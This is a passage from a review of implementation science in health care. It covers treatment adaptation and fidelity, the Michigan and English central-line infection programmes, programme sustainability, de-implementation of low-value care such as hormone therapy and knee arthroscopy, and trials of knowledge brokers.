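Their alternative, the Dynamic Sustainability Framework, has three levels: the treatment, the practice setting, and the wider system of laws, markets and populations. All three keep changing, so a treatment that suited a clinic at the start may stop suiting it. Clinics should therefore keep measuring how well the treatment fits and how patients do, and adjust it accordingly. If they do, the benefit could hold steady or grow. Chambers and colleagues compare this to software, which developers expect to improve with each release, and to the flu vaccine, which changes as the virus does.

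The vaccine comparison also shows that the framework depends on data. Specialists change the vaccine using data on which strains are circulating, but a clinic that drops two sessions of a therapy usually has nothing comparable. Chambers and colleagues note that clinics seldom collect patients' outcomes in routine practice. Without those outcomes, a clinic cannot tell whether a change is an improvement or program drift.

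The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Chambers and colleagues accept checks on fidelity where researchers know which components matter, and they present their own claims as hypotheses to test. Carroll's group accepts local changes as long as the essential components are kept. The two sides still disagree about how often anyone knows which components are essential.

### Telling the core from the rest

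Researchers can ask a programme's designers which parts are essential, but the designers may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues prefer component analysis, which compares studies of the same programme to see which parts are associated with good results. Suppose a parenting course has group sessions, practice at home and a monthly visit. If families do equally well with and without the visits, but badly without the practice, then the practice is essential and clinics can drop the visits. The comparison can mislead if clinics drop the visits only for families who are coping well. Randomly assigning families to versions with and without visits would avoid this. Where nobody has done such work, Carroll and colleagues say that clinics should deliver the whole programme.

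The core may also depend on who receives the programme. *The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) gives the example of a component that teaches basic facts about health, which may be essential for one population and unnecessary for another that already knows them. It also cites a proposal to define the core by its function instead of form. On that view, a clinic could replace a written exercise with a conversation if both teach the same skill.

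Researchers can measure fidelity once they know what staff should deliver. Carroll and colleagues equate it with adherence, which has four parts.

| Part of adherence | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Did staff deliver the prescribed material? | Trained coders scored videotapes of a 13-session course for parents in stepfamilies |
| Coverage | Did everyone who should have received it do so? | Researchers in Singapore checked a care programme's administrative records |
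| Frequency | Did it happen as often as prescribed? | Staff of a violence prevention programme answered surveys and interviews |
| Duration | Did it last as long as prescribed? | Staff at a residential drug treatment programme for teenagers logged their hours |

The teenagers' programme spent only about half the required time on the prescribed activities. The violence prevention programme achieved high fidelity in little more than half of cases.

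Adherence also depends on the complexity of the programme, the support staff receive, the quality of their delivery, and the response of participants and staff. In one study, GPs were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. Many programmes relied on training, manuals or feedback to support staff, but Carroll and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether these raised fidelity.

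A fidelity score can leave room for adaptation if it covers only a method's core elements. INTERCARE, a nurse-led programme that reduced unplanned hospital admissions from nursing homes, had minimum requirements for each core element. *Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)* scored the homes against those minimums, so a home could vary everything else without losing points.

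### Recording what changed

People can learn from a change to a treatment only if someone records it, so Stirman and colleagues developed FRAME, a scheme for reporting modifications. A modification is any change to the treatment, and an adaptation is a planned modification. The scheme has eight elements, shown here for an imaginary clinic that cuts a parenting course from thirteen sessions to seven.

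| Element | At the imaginary clinic |
|---|---|
| When and how in the rollout it happened | Three months after the start |
| Whether staff planned it | No, they reacted to falling attendance |
| Who decided | The two trainers, without their manager |
| What they modified | The content of the course |
| For whom | Every family at the clinic |
| Type of change | They shortened the talks and removed role-play |
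| Whether it kept the core | No, if role-play is the part that teaches the skills |
| Goal and reason | To keep parents coming, because many worked shifts |

The last two entries matter most for judging the change. Cutting sessions to save money may have different effects from cutting them so that shift workers can attend. For the core, FRAME also lets researchers record "unknown" when neither theory nor evidence indicates whether the altered part is essential, and researchers who use this code honestly may need it often.

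Stirman and colleagues compare three ways of finding out how therapists change a method and why. Observers can spot changes that therapists do not notice or would rather not admit, but they cannot see the reasons for them. Therapists can fill in a checklist after each session, though they may misjudge whether a change affects the method's core. Interviews are best at bringing out reasons, but researchers cannot repeat them often.

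A completed record of changes does not show that they helped. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* reports 32 modifications to a course for people who look after relatives with dementia. The team adapting the course coded all 32 of its own changes as consistent with fidelity, and even if it was right, that would show only that the core of the course survived. Linking changes to outcomes is harder than judging fidelity. If therapists add sessions mainly for their sickest patients, the longer version will look worse than the standard one, even if the extra sessions helped.

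### Central-line infections in Michigan

The best-known attempt to repeat a success elsewhere concerns central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along these tubes into the blood and cause an infection. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* cites an estimate of 82,000 such infections a year in intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths.

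The Michigan Keystone project tried to get intensive care staff to follow five practices: clean their hands, disinfect the skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and remove catheters that patients no longer need. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) that, across 103 units, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter in place) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to 0 within three months, so at least half of the units were reporting no infections.

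The project had no comparison group, but later studies that had one suggest it did some good. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The paper also cites a cluster randomised trial outside Michigan, in which infections fell faster in hospitals with the programme than in hospitals without it.

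*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) offers a more complicated explanation of Michigan's results than the simple checklist of five practices that many people credited. It describes six mechanisms. Units wanted to match their peers. Regular meetings tied them into a network. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve together, much as members of a social movement do. Several interventions together built a commitment to doing better. Infection data put pressure on poor performers. Organisers relied on persuasion but kept some sanctions in reserve.

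This account is plausible but untested. Two of its authors had led the project, and nobody had observed the units at the time with these mechanisms in mind.

### England tries to match Michigan

From April 2009 to March 2011, an English government agency ran Matching Michigan in nearly every intensive care unit in the country. It used much the same practices and tools as the Michigan project but organised them differently.

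| | Michigan Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Start | All units together, with six weeks of weekly teleconferences | Four groups in turn, with training in data collection |
| Meetings | Workshops for the whole state every six months | Two training events for each group |
| The practices | A checklist that was new to the units | Largely government policy since 2007 |
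| Who counted infections | Infection control staff from outside the unit, at the organisers' request | Each unit chose its own method |
| Mean rate at the start | 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.7 in the first group of adult units |
| Mean rate at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 across all adult units |

England's final infection rates matched Michigan's. But the intensive care units joined the programme in groups, one after another, as in a stepped wedge trial, so Bion, Richardson and colleagues could compare units in the programme with units still waiting to join (*Matching Michigan*). Rates fell just as fast in the waiting units, and each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached after its training. The decline did not speed up after training. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Bion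 and colleagues concluded that the 60 per cent fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service.

A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole fall to the programme. A similar trend in Michigan would have inflated the Keystone result too. American rates had been dropping steeply since 1990, according to an analysis cited by Dixon-Woods and colleagues, but the randomised trial makes it unlikely that this trend explains the whole result.

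Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 19 English units to find out why the programme had added so little. They observed for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 participating units, staff in one said the programme had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had boosted existing efforts. In the other 11, staff gave it little credit. Many thought they had already solved the problem. One consultant said the only new requirement was to wear a hat. In another unit, somebody had crossed out the title on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

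Delivery of the programme was patchy. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff were supposed to use the checklist while inserting a line, and two used it that way consistently. Three distributed the survey meant to start discussions about safety, and three displayed their infection rates for staff. Yet the observers saw staff using the recommended practices widely in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme.

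The English study undermines the simple argument for fidelity. If few units used the checklist as intended and infection rates still reached Michigan's level, the checklist was not essential. The practices themselves probably were, and English hospitals had found other ways to establish them under pressure from earlier government campaigns. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that a copy should reproduce a programme's mechanisms as well as its components, and that England failed to do so because units had little contact with each other and the agency in charge was one that many staff distrusted.

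The English results are not enough to support that argument. The English units started at 3.7, compared with 7.7 for the Keystone units, so they had less to gain, and in any given month almost two-thirds of them reported no infections. Even a perfect copy of Keystone might not have beaten the trend. The programme may also have done more than the figures suggest, because the waiting units were not fully insulated from it.

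The unit that changed most offers the strongest evidence that the programme could work. Its staff were shocked to discover a high infection rate. A determined consultant then had senior nurses observe every insertion, including his own, and encouraged them to interrupt if anyone broke the rules. The unit said that its rate fell to zero, although the researchers could not verify this. Infection data did not prompt change everywhere. Some units dismissed high rates as bad data, and others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change. Julian Bion, the programme's senior clinical lead, co-wrote both the ethnography and the evaluation, which is some reason for caution about the ethnography's finding that the interventions themselves were sound.

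### How long do programmes last?

Infection rates in Keystone units were still low 18 months after the units had taken part, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety. Few programmes have such a record. Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues (2012), in *The sustainability of new programs and innovations*, noted that researchers had studied how programmes start much more than what happens to them afterwards. Chambers and colleagues blame short research grants and decision-makers' short time horizons.

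The most quoted estimate comes from a review by Scheirer. *A cross-case analysis of developing program sustainability and institutionalization in early stages* reports that the review found 60 per cent or more of sites kept up at least some of their activities after their funding ended. The figure is hard to interpret because of the words "at least some". Suppose 100 clinics ran a therapy programme on a grant that ended two years ago. Sixty still offer some part of it, 35 still deliver all the core sessions, and 15 can show that patients still benefit. A researcher could truthfully report that 60, 35 or 15 per cent had sustained the programme, depending on the definition.

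Published definitions differ in this way. Many writers use "sustainability" to mean continued use, but Chambers and colleagues use it to mean how far a treatment keeps delivering its intended benefits after outside support ends. Under Moore and colleagues' definition, the programme can evolve as long as it continues to produce benefits. A clinic that has replaced half of a programme but still helps its patients would meet Moore's definition but fail a test based on fidelity. Researchers also check at different times, and a programme that survives for six months may not survive for three years.

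The same factors recur across this research, even though the rates are hard to compare. More than three-quarters of the studies in Scheirer's review mentioned leaders who could argue effectively for the programme. Staff's belief in its benefits often mattered, as did outside supporters who helped to find money. Other researchers stress long-term funding, training and supervision, and Chambers and colleagues cite evidence that measuring patients' results over time helps a programme survive. Most of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a programme's survival can itself give staff reason to believe in its benefits.

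Staff turnover can make a programme fade without anyone deciding to end it. *Exploring contextual barriers and facilitators to sustaining mental health integration* describes a programme in Lagos that trained more than 800 non-specialist health workers to treat conditions such as depression and epilepsy. About 30 per cent of providers left each year. If that rate held and nobody trained replacements, only about a third of the trained providers would remain after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Each month, 30 per cent of facilities also ran out of medicines.

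The Lagos researchers argue that some of the resulting program drift helped to keep the programme going. That may be true, since a clinic short of staff may have to choose between a reduced service and none. But clinics need data on patients' results to know whether the reduced service still helps them. Chambers and colleagues want clinics to collect such data partly so that they can stop treatments that do no good.

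## How are practices that do not work abandoned?

Evidence that a treatment does no good is seldom enough to end its use. By the time the evidence arrives, doctors have used the treatment for years, patients expect it, and hospitals may depend on the income. De-implementation means reducing or stopping a practice that is ineffective, harmful or not worth its cost. *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions* (Norton and Chambers, 2020) divides it into four actions.

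| Action | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nobody gets the practice any more | A regulator takes a drug off the market |
| Replace | Clinicians switch to a better-supported practice for the same problem | Physiotherapy instead of opioids as the first treatment for acute back pain |
| Reduce | Patients get it less often or at a lower dose | Screening every five years instead of every three |
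| Restrict | Fewer kinds of patient, professional or clinic use it | Screening only people at high risk |

Norton and Chambers also sort unwanted practices by the evidence about them. A practice is ineffective if good studies have shown that it doesn't work, and contradicted if a better study has overturned a weaker one that supported it. The evidence is mixed if the studies are evenly divided, and the practice is untested if there are hardly any. A hospital has good reason to remove a practice that trials have refuted, but if the evidence is mixed, it may do better to restrict the practice while researchers find out whom it helps.

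### Why stopping differs from starting

A hospital has to act to abandon an old practice, just as it does to adopt a new one. Habit is a large part of why old practices continue. For example, a doctor may order daily blood tests because the electronic order form already includes them. Norton and Chambers suggest changing such forms or requiring written authorisation, either of which interrupts the habit.

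People also have something to lose when a practice is abandoned. A hospital may lose revenue or its edge over competitors. Doctors fear that a patient will sue over a missed diagnosis, and they may resist evidence against a practice because it conflicts with their belief that they give good care. Patients may fear a late diagnosis, assume that more care is better, or suspect that the hospital is withholding treatment. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, would strengthen all these reactions, though Norton and Chambers do not discuss it.

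The benefits of stopping are also hard to see. Suppose doctors stop scanning 1,000 patients with ordinary headaches. Fifty of them avoid a false alarm and the tests that would have followed, while one has a tumour that a scan would have found sooner. None of the fifty knows what they avoided, but the doctor of the patient with the tumour will remember the case. Norton and Chambers warn that an experience like that may make a doctor reluctant to give up other practices.

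### Two trials from 2002

In 2002, trials produced evidence against two treatments common in the United States. Use of one fell sharply within a year or two, while surgeons kept performing the other for much longer.

Hormone therapy replaces hormones that women lose at menopause. American prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, and *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) attributes the long growth in use to a widespread belief in its health benefits. Observational studies had suggested that it protected women against heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a large placebo-controlled trial, tested this. In May 2002 its monitoring board recommended halting the part that studied oestrogen combined with progestin. According to the *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, the result for breast cancer had crossed a limit set for stopping the trial,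 and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits.

*Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* reports that prescriptions for Prempro, a combined pill, fell by 66 per cent. Prescriptions for Premarin, an oestrogen-only pill that the halted part of the trial had not tested, fell by 33 per cent. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) traced use through a national survey whose interviewers asked to see people's medicine containers. The share of postmenopausal women on hormone therapy fell from 29.5 per cent in 2001–02 to 16.2 per cent in 2003–04 and 4.7 per cent in 2017–20.

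The other treatment was knee arthroscopy, a keyhole operation. Moseley and colleagues found that using it to clean out arthritic knees worked no better than sham surgery. In the VA health system, the share of patients with newly diagnosed knee arthritis who had an arthroscopy within a year rose from 2.9 per cent in 2002 to 4.1 per cent in 2010. VA surgeons are on salary, so per-operation fees cannot explain the increase. Some of these operations may have been justified, for instance to remove loose fragments, and with a rate this low there may have been few unnecessary ones to cut.

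Knee arthroscopy did decline elsewhere, but slowly. In Florida, the rate fell from 449 to 345 per 100,000 people between 2002 and 2015, according to Harvard Health's *Surgeons are doing fewer knee surgeries*, with the steepest fall after a second negative trial in 2008. The drop was 23 per cent in 13 years, compared with 45 per cent in about two years for hormone therapy.

*Changes within clinical practice after a randomized controlled trial* found that arthritis alone accounted for 10.6 per cent of knee arthroscopies before the 2002 trial and 7.2 per cent afterwards, a fall of about 4,000 cases a year. But cases of arthritis with a torn meniscus, the knee's pad of cartilage, rose by about 6,400 a year. Surgeons may have been recording the same kinds of patients under a different diagnosis, or they may have judged that the trial did not apply to torn cartilage, which later trials examined.

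### Why one fell faster

The hormone trial found harm, whereas the knee trial found only a lack of benefit. A woman can also stop taking a pill on her own, but knee surgery depends on a surgeon, whose training and often income favour operating. *Trends in the Use of Knee Arthroscopy in Adults* (Howard, 2018), the source of the Florida figures, notes that American payment rules reward surgery.

Hormone therapy offers a partial test of these explanations, because a trial published in 1998 had also been unfavourable. In Marin County, California, use of combined hormones fell by only 14 per cent between that trial and 2001, and then by 57 per cent after the 2002 results, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. The pills were as easy to stop in 1998 as in 2002, so ease of stopping cannot explain the difference. The news about breast cancer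 probably mattered more, especially in a county known for high rates of the disease, though the 2002 trial also added to doubts raised by the 1998 one.

Surgeons do not always hold on to their procedures, and vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a collapsed vertebra to relieve pain, is an example. American rates of vertebroplasty and a related procedure rose by 741 per cent from 2001 to 2008, according to *Unwarranted regional variation in vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty in Switzerland*. Two trials in 2009 then found vertebroplasty no better than a sham procedure. Ong, Beall and colleagues (2017), in *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality*, report that use fell steeply afterwards and attribute the fall to fewer referrals. Doctors who refer patients for the procedure do not lose a fee when they stop.

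Fewer referrals may also have helped end the growth of arthroscopy in Finland, where knee operations peaked in 2006. In *When taking a step back is a veritable leap forward*, Ardern, Paatela and colleagues (2020) suggest that family doctors sent fewer patients to surgeons, individual surgeons abandoned the operation, and press coverage changed patients' minds. Neither specialist societies nor the government led the change. Many international societies still endorsed the operation, and the government's advisory council recommended against public provision only in 2017, almost a decade after the first surgeons had stopped. These explanations are the impressions of a group that had long campaigned on the evidence, and the effects were not measured.

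Official advice can still speed up the abandonment of a practice. *Impact of a national guideline on use of knee arthroscopy* found no immediate change after a Swedish guideline advised against the operation, but two years later the share of patients having it was 28.6 per cent lower than the earlier trend predicted (confidence interval 9.3 to 47.8).

### Choosing Wisely: what a list can do

Choosing Wisely is the best-known attempt to reduce many practices at once. The American Board of Internal Medicine Foundation launched it in April 2012. It asks medical societies to publish short lists of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question, and according to *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments* it now has campaigns in more than 15 countries. *Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal Medicine Residents*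 describes how six hospital doctors chose the Swiss list for hospital medicine. They weighed the evidence, how common each practice was, the possible savings, and the risks and benefits to patients. Their list included daily blood tests for patients whose condition had not changed.

Letting societies write their own lists won the campaign professional support, but it also let them protect their members' income. Ishani Ganguli of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues examined all 626 American recommendations made by March 2021. Most concerned services that did not affect the revenue of the society naming them, Health Imaging reported.

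The American lists had grown from 45 items to more than 600 in nine years, yet BenefitsPRO's *Reducing low value care* (2021) called progress in reducing use and spending "modest at best". The Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of "Choosing Wisely"?* reports that the share of Medicare patients receiving any low-value service fell by only 2.7 per cent from 2014 to 2018, and that about a third still received at least one. Opioid prescriptions for back pain rose over the same period.

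Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services*, reviewed 131 articles on the American Choosing Wisely campaign. Publishing the recommendations alone achieved the intended result in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent when a health system did something to apply them, such as giving clinicians feedback or changing its ordering software. These active efforts succeeded in 77 per cent of cases when they had several components and 47 per cent when they had one.

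These figures count successes without measuring their size. Only 17 per cent of the studies had a control group, so some of the successes may reflect a decline that had already begun. *Choosing Wisely in pediatric healthcare* found that in 36 American children's hospitals, use of several listed practices fell steadily from 2008, five years before the relevant list appeared.

### What randomised trials add

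Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023), in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, considered only randomised trials and found 121. In the 73 with comparable data, use of the targeted practice fell by a median of 17 per cent more than under usual care, and the middle half of the results ran from 7 to 42 per cent. Programmes with several components did little better than those with one (20 against 15 per cent), which weakens Cliff's finding. But in trials that compared programmes directly, those with more components achieved larger reductions.

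*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 trials and pooled the results of 69. More than half of the 140 aimed to cut antibiotic use. The table gives the estimated change in low-value care compared with no intervention.

| Strategy | Trials | Change (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | −10% (−21 to +2) | Low |
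| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25 to 0) | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with decision support | 4 | −16% (−55 to +37) | Very low |
| Educating clinicians, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32 to −13) | Moderate |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | −30% (−43 to −13) | Low |
| Educating both, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58 to 0) | Low |

Education combined with feedback has the firmest support, but its effect varied so much between trials that a clinic copying the approach could plausibly see no reduction in low-value care. Decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians as they order a test or drug, has had too few trials in primary care to judge. However, *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) found that changes to infrastructure and workflow, which include decision support, consistently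 reduced low-value care. The paper is an overview of 46 reviews, though, and these often described the strategies too vaguely to tell which change had helped.

The effect of payment is the largest gap in this evidence. Only two of the 73 trials that Heus and colleagues analysed used a financial intervention, with a median reduction of 7 per cent. Governments rarely randomise payment rules, so the evidence on them comes from cases like arthroscopy. Medicare stopped covering the cleaning-out operation for arthritis in 2003, and its use in Florida fell by 47 per cent between 2001 and 2010. But the 2002 trial could have caused some of that fall, and surgeons could have billed similar work as meniscus operations, which the count left out.

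### Do adoption frameworks still apply?

Most barriers to stopping a practice fit the existing frameworks. In CFIR, the checklist of organisational determinants, lost revenue belongs under financing and fear of lawsuits belongs under policies and laws. In COM-B, habit is part of automatic motivation. A team investigating why surgeons still operate on arthritic knees could therefore start with the usual interview questions, provided it also asked what people would lose by stopping.

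Lists of strategies need more changes. Kien and colleagues had to add entries to the ERIC list, including accountability tools, which remind clinicians not to use a practice and hold them responsible if they do, and conversation guides, which help doctors and patients agree to go without it. *Defining and conceptualizing outcomes for de-implementation* reports that scholars increasingly regard de-implementation as distinct from implementation. But in a 2022 study of Canadian hospitals, *Understanding low-value care and associated de-implementation processes*, Parker, Kastner and colleagues noted that little was known about whether the two processes differ.

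The trials suggest that the methods work about as well for abandoning practices as for adopting them. Education with feedback cut low-value care by about 7 percentage points, close to the average gain of 6.2 points that Cochrane found for audit and feedback. The methods also have the same weaknesses in both uses. Heus and colleagues found no advantage for programmes that identified barriers beforehand, which achieved a median reduction of 15 per cent, against 21 per cent for the rest. Raudasoja and colleagues found no credible benefit from basing a programme on theory. Theoretical frameworks have had little testing, however, since only 48 of the 227 trials in *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* described a theoretical basis.

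Abandoning a practice differs in kind from adopting one because the desired outcome is different. A hospital wants every eligible patient to get a proven treatment, but it does not want antibiotic use to reach zero, so it has to know which prescriptions were inappropriate to judge success. Among the trials that Heus and colleagues reviewed, 65 per cent measured the total volume of care and 39 per cent measured low-value care itself. A fall in total volume could mean that some patients who needed the drug did not get it.

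### Losing care that patients needed

Use of hormone therapy may have fallen too far. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that women in the 2002 trial were 63 on average and often more than ten years past menopause, so it was unclear whether the results applied to younger women. Many doctors stopped prescribing hormones and many patients stopped taking them anyway. Among women aged 52 to 64, use fell from 38.5 per cent in 2001–02 to 4.5 per cent in 2017–20, although hormone therapy is the most effective treatment for hot flushes. In the terms of Norton and Chambers, the evidence supported restriction. American guidance now advises against hormones for preventing chronic disease, but supports tailoring them to women with symptoms.

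Hormone use has not recovered, even though a 2017 follow-up of the trial found no increase in long-term deaths (Chueh, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *The 2017 Women's Health Initiative study and use of hormone therapy*). Only about 3.5 per cent of American women in their fifties, the group most likely to benefit, used hormones in 2023 (Thompson, 2026, *Menopause Hormone Therapy Use Drops Sharply Across United States*). Nobody has established the right rate, and many women have mild symptoms or prefer not to take hormones. But about 30 per cent of women have severe symptoms, so some are probably missing out on a treatment that would help them.

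Claims of this kind need the same scrutiny as claims for the original treatment. Ong and colleagues found that deaths among patients with collapsed vertebrae rose as vertebroplasty and the related procedure declined. Their data were observational, and patients fit enough for a procedure tend to live longer with or without it. Three of the five researchers worked for a consultancy and another for a spine clinic.

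Organisations also end good programmes by mistake. *Taking stock* describes "mis-implementation", which covers both dropping what works and continuing what does not. *So what?* reports that almost 40 per cent of evidence-based programmes in US state health departments end when they should continue.

The trials of deliberate de-implementation are more reassuring, but they seldom measured harm. Raudasoja and colleagues found 140 such trials. Only 14 reported health outcomes, and none of those found that patients did worse. Seventeen measured whether patients still got appropriate care, and one of those suggested that such care may have decreased. Half of the trials followed up for less than about ten months, which is too short to detect harms that take years to develop.

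## Does it help to put brokers or partnerships between researchers and users?

Before a hospital can adopt or drop a practice, someone has to find the research, judge whether it is sound and work out what it means for the hospital's wards. Few managers have the time or training for this. Some health services therefore employ knowledge brokers, who do this work alongside the managers. Others involve managers and clinicians in the research so that it answers questions they have.

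### The Knowledge-to-Action cycle

Both approaches fit into the Knowledge-to-Action cycle, a model of how research gets into use. Graham, Logan and colleagues presented it in *Lost in Knowledge Translation* (2006), partly to reduce confusion over terms. Their survey of 33 agencies that fund applied research, in nine countries, had found 29 terms for all or part of the process.

The model has a funnel at its centre. Single studies of mixed quality go in at the top. Reviewers combine the studies that address the same question, and others turn the reviews into guidelines, decision aids and other tools that busy clinicians can use. An action cycle of seven steps surrounds the funnel. The table shows these steps in a Canadian project on swallowing problems after a stroke, one of the examples in Field, Booth and colleagues (2014), *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice*.

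| Step | In the stroke project |
|---|---|
| Identify a problem and the relevant research | Speech therapists were not using a recommended tool, although they had had training in it |
| Adapt the research to the setting | Researchers and therapists discussed how it applied to the therapists' own patients |
| Assess barriers | Lack of time, competing priorities, discomfort with the technology, and uncertainty over which patients were suitable |
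| Choose and carry out strategies | Individual training, and help on site with selecting patients |
| Monitor use | Mentors followed each therapist's progress |
| Evaluate outcomes | Researchers interviewed the therapists |
| Sustain use | Therapists could still call on the mentors |

Teams can take the steps out of order or go back to an earlier one. For example, if monitoring shows that nobody is using the research, the team reexamines the barriers to using it. Graham and colleagues also want teams to decide what counts as use. Research can change what people think, change what they do, or help them justify something they already wanted. Only a change in what people do is likely to help patients directly, and the stroke project's interviews could not show whether patients swallowed any better.

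Few teams use the whole model. Field and colleagues found 146 papers up to mid-2013 that claimed to apply it, but 62 of them did little more than cite it. Ten used it to design, run and evaluate a project, and none of the ten described every phase of both the funnel and the cycle. Some teams may have done more than they reported. Sustaining use is the step that researchers neglect most. The review *Trainee-led research using an integrated knowledge translation or other research partnership approaches* matched 34 studies to the step of adapting research to a setting and one to sustaining its use. During the pandemic, staff at a Welsh centre producing rapid evidence reviews left some steps incomplete because they had too little time and too many reports (*Knowledge mobilisation of rapid evidence reviews*).

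Using only part of the model is not necessarily a fault, since Graham's group expected different people to handle different phases. But Field and colleagues did not compare projects that followed the model with projects that didn't, so its popularity isn't evidence that following it gets more research used.

### What a broker does all week

A knowledge broker links people who produce research with people who could use it. "Boundary spanner" is a wider term for anyone whose work connects groups that would otherwise have little contact, such as a nurse who spends part of her week in a university department. Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers*, reviewed 22 studies from health care and found brokers in three overlapping roles. They find and summarise research, introduce people and keep groups in touch, and teach people to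 find and judge evidence themselves. Some brokers work for the organisation they help, and others advise it from outside.

*A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) uses the daily journal of one outside broker, who served 30 Canadian public health departments in 2005, to show how the broker's time was divided. About a fifth went on workshops and online training, and the rest on contact with the departments and preparing for it. Preparation alone took 40 to 50 per cent of the broker's time early on and 30 per cent later. The broker followed new publications through journal alerts, checked the quality of reports that staff sent in, and sat in on planning meetings. Each department was offered a visit of one or two days, and audiences ranged from one person to more than 100. A full-time broker serving 30 departments has little more than an hour a week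 for each.

### The Canadian trial

That broker was part of a randomised trial, which Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) report in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*. They invited all 141 public health departments in Canada and 108 agreed. The topic was how to promote healthy weight in children, on which the researchers had found seven good systematic reviews. They randomised 36 departments to each of three levels of support:

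- access to a website that held the reviews and short summaries of them
- the website, plus seven weekly emails to the person in charge of the topic, each linking to one review
- the website and the emails, plus a broker (a second, part-time broker served the six French-speaking departments in this group)

The main outcome was the manager's own rating, from 1 to 7, of how far research had informed a recent decision. The rating started at about 5.5 and rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The second outcome was how many policies and programme features the department said it had in place, out of 11 that the reviews supported.

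| Support | Policies at the start | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | −0.5 |

The email group gained 1.67 more policies than the website group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). The broker group did no better than the website group, with a difference of −0.19 (−1.50 to 1.12).

Dobbins and colleagues conclude that a well-aimed message can work better than a broker. But the broker's departments got the same emails, so if the emails worked, those departments should have gained too, unless the broker cancelled the benefit. The researchers suggest that the broker spent the year building skills, which may have slowed decisions. It is at least as likely that the email group, which began a full policy behind, was partly catching up. By the end it led the website group by only about 0.7 of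 a policy.

The effect of the broker also depended on research culture, meaning how highly a department said it valued research in its decisions. The broker group improved most where that score was fairly low (4 out of 7), but where it was high (6 out of 7), the email group improved most and the broker group declined. Perhaps staff who already value research only need somebody to send it to them, while others need help to see the point of it. This pattern could help a department decide whether to hire a broker, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 30 departments in each group supplied final data, and the researchers had predicted that departments with a strong research culture would gain more from the support, which was the opposite of what happened with the broker.

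### Later evidence on brokers

Of the 22 studies in Bornbaum's review, eight reported whether anything had changed, and the reviewers judged two to be rigorous. One was the Canadian trial. The other, by Dianne Russell and colleagues, followed physiotherapists who treated children and had a broker working in their clinic. The therapists' knowledge of four assessment tools rose and was still higher a year later, and they reported using three of the tools more. The two results may differ because Russell's brokers were colleagues and the Canadian ones were outsiders. But Russell's study compared the same therapists before and after and relied on their own reports, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A strong research culture was also associated with more use of one of the tools, which is hard to reconcile with the Canadian finding that brokers help most where that culture is weak.

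A larger trial tested whether brokers could change how hospitals spend money on weekend staff. Physiotherapists and similar staff in Australia and New Zealand often work weekends on general hospital wards, where the benefit is doubtful, and less often in rehabilitation units, where trials show that weekend work shortens patients' stays. In *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination*, Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021) tried to persuade managers to move weekend staff from the wards to rehabilitation. They randomised 45 hospitals or hospital networks, with 833 wards between them, to no support, a written recommendation, or the recommendation plus a broker who worked by webinar, telephone and email. After a year, no organisation in the broker group had moved closer to the recommendation, while three of the 16 that received only the written recommendation had moved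 partway towards it.

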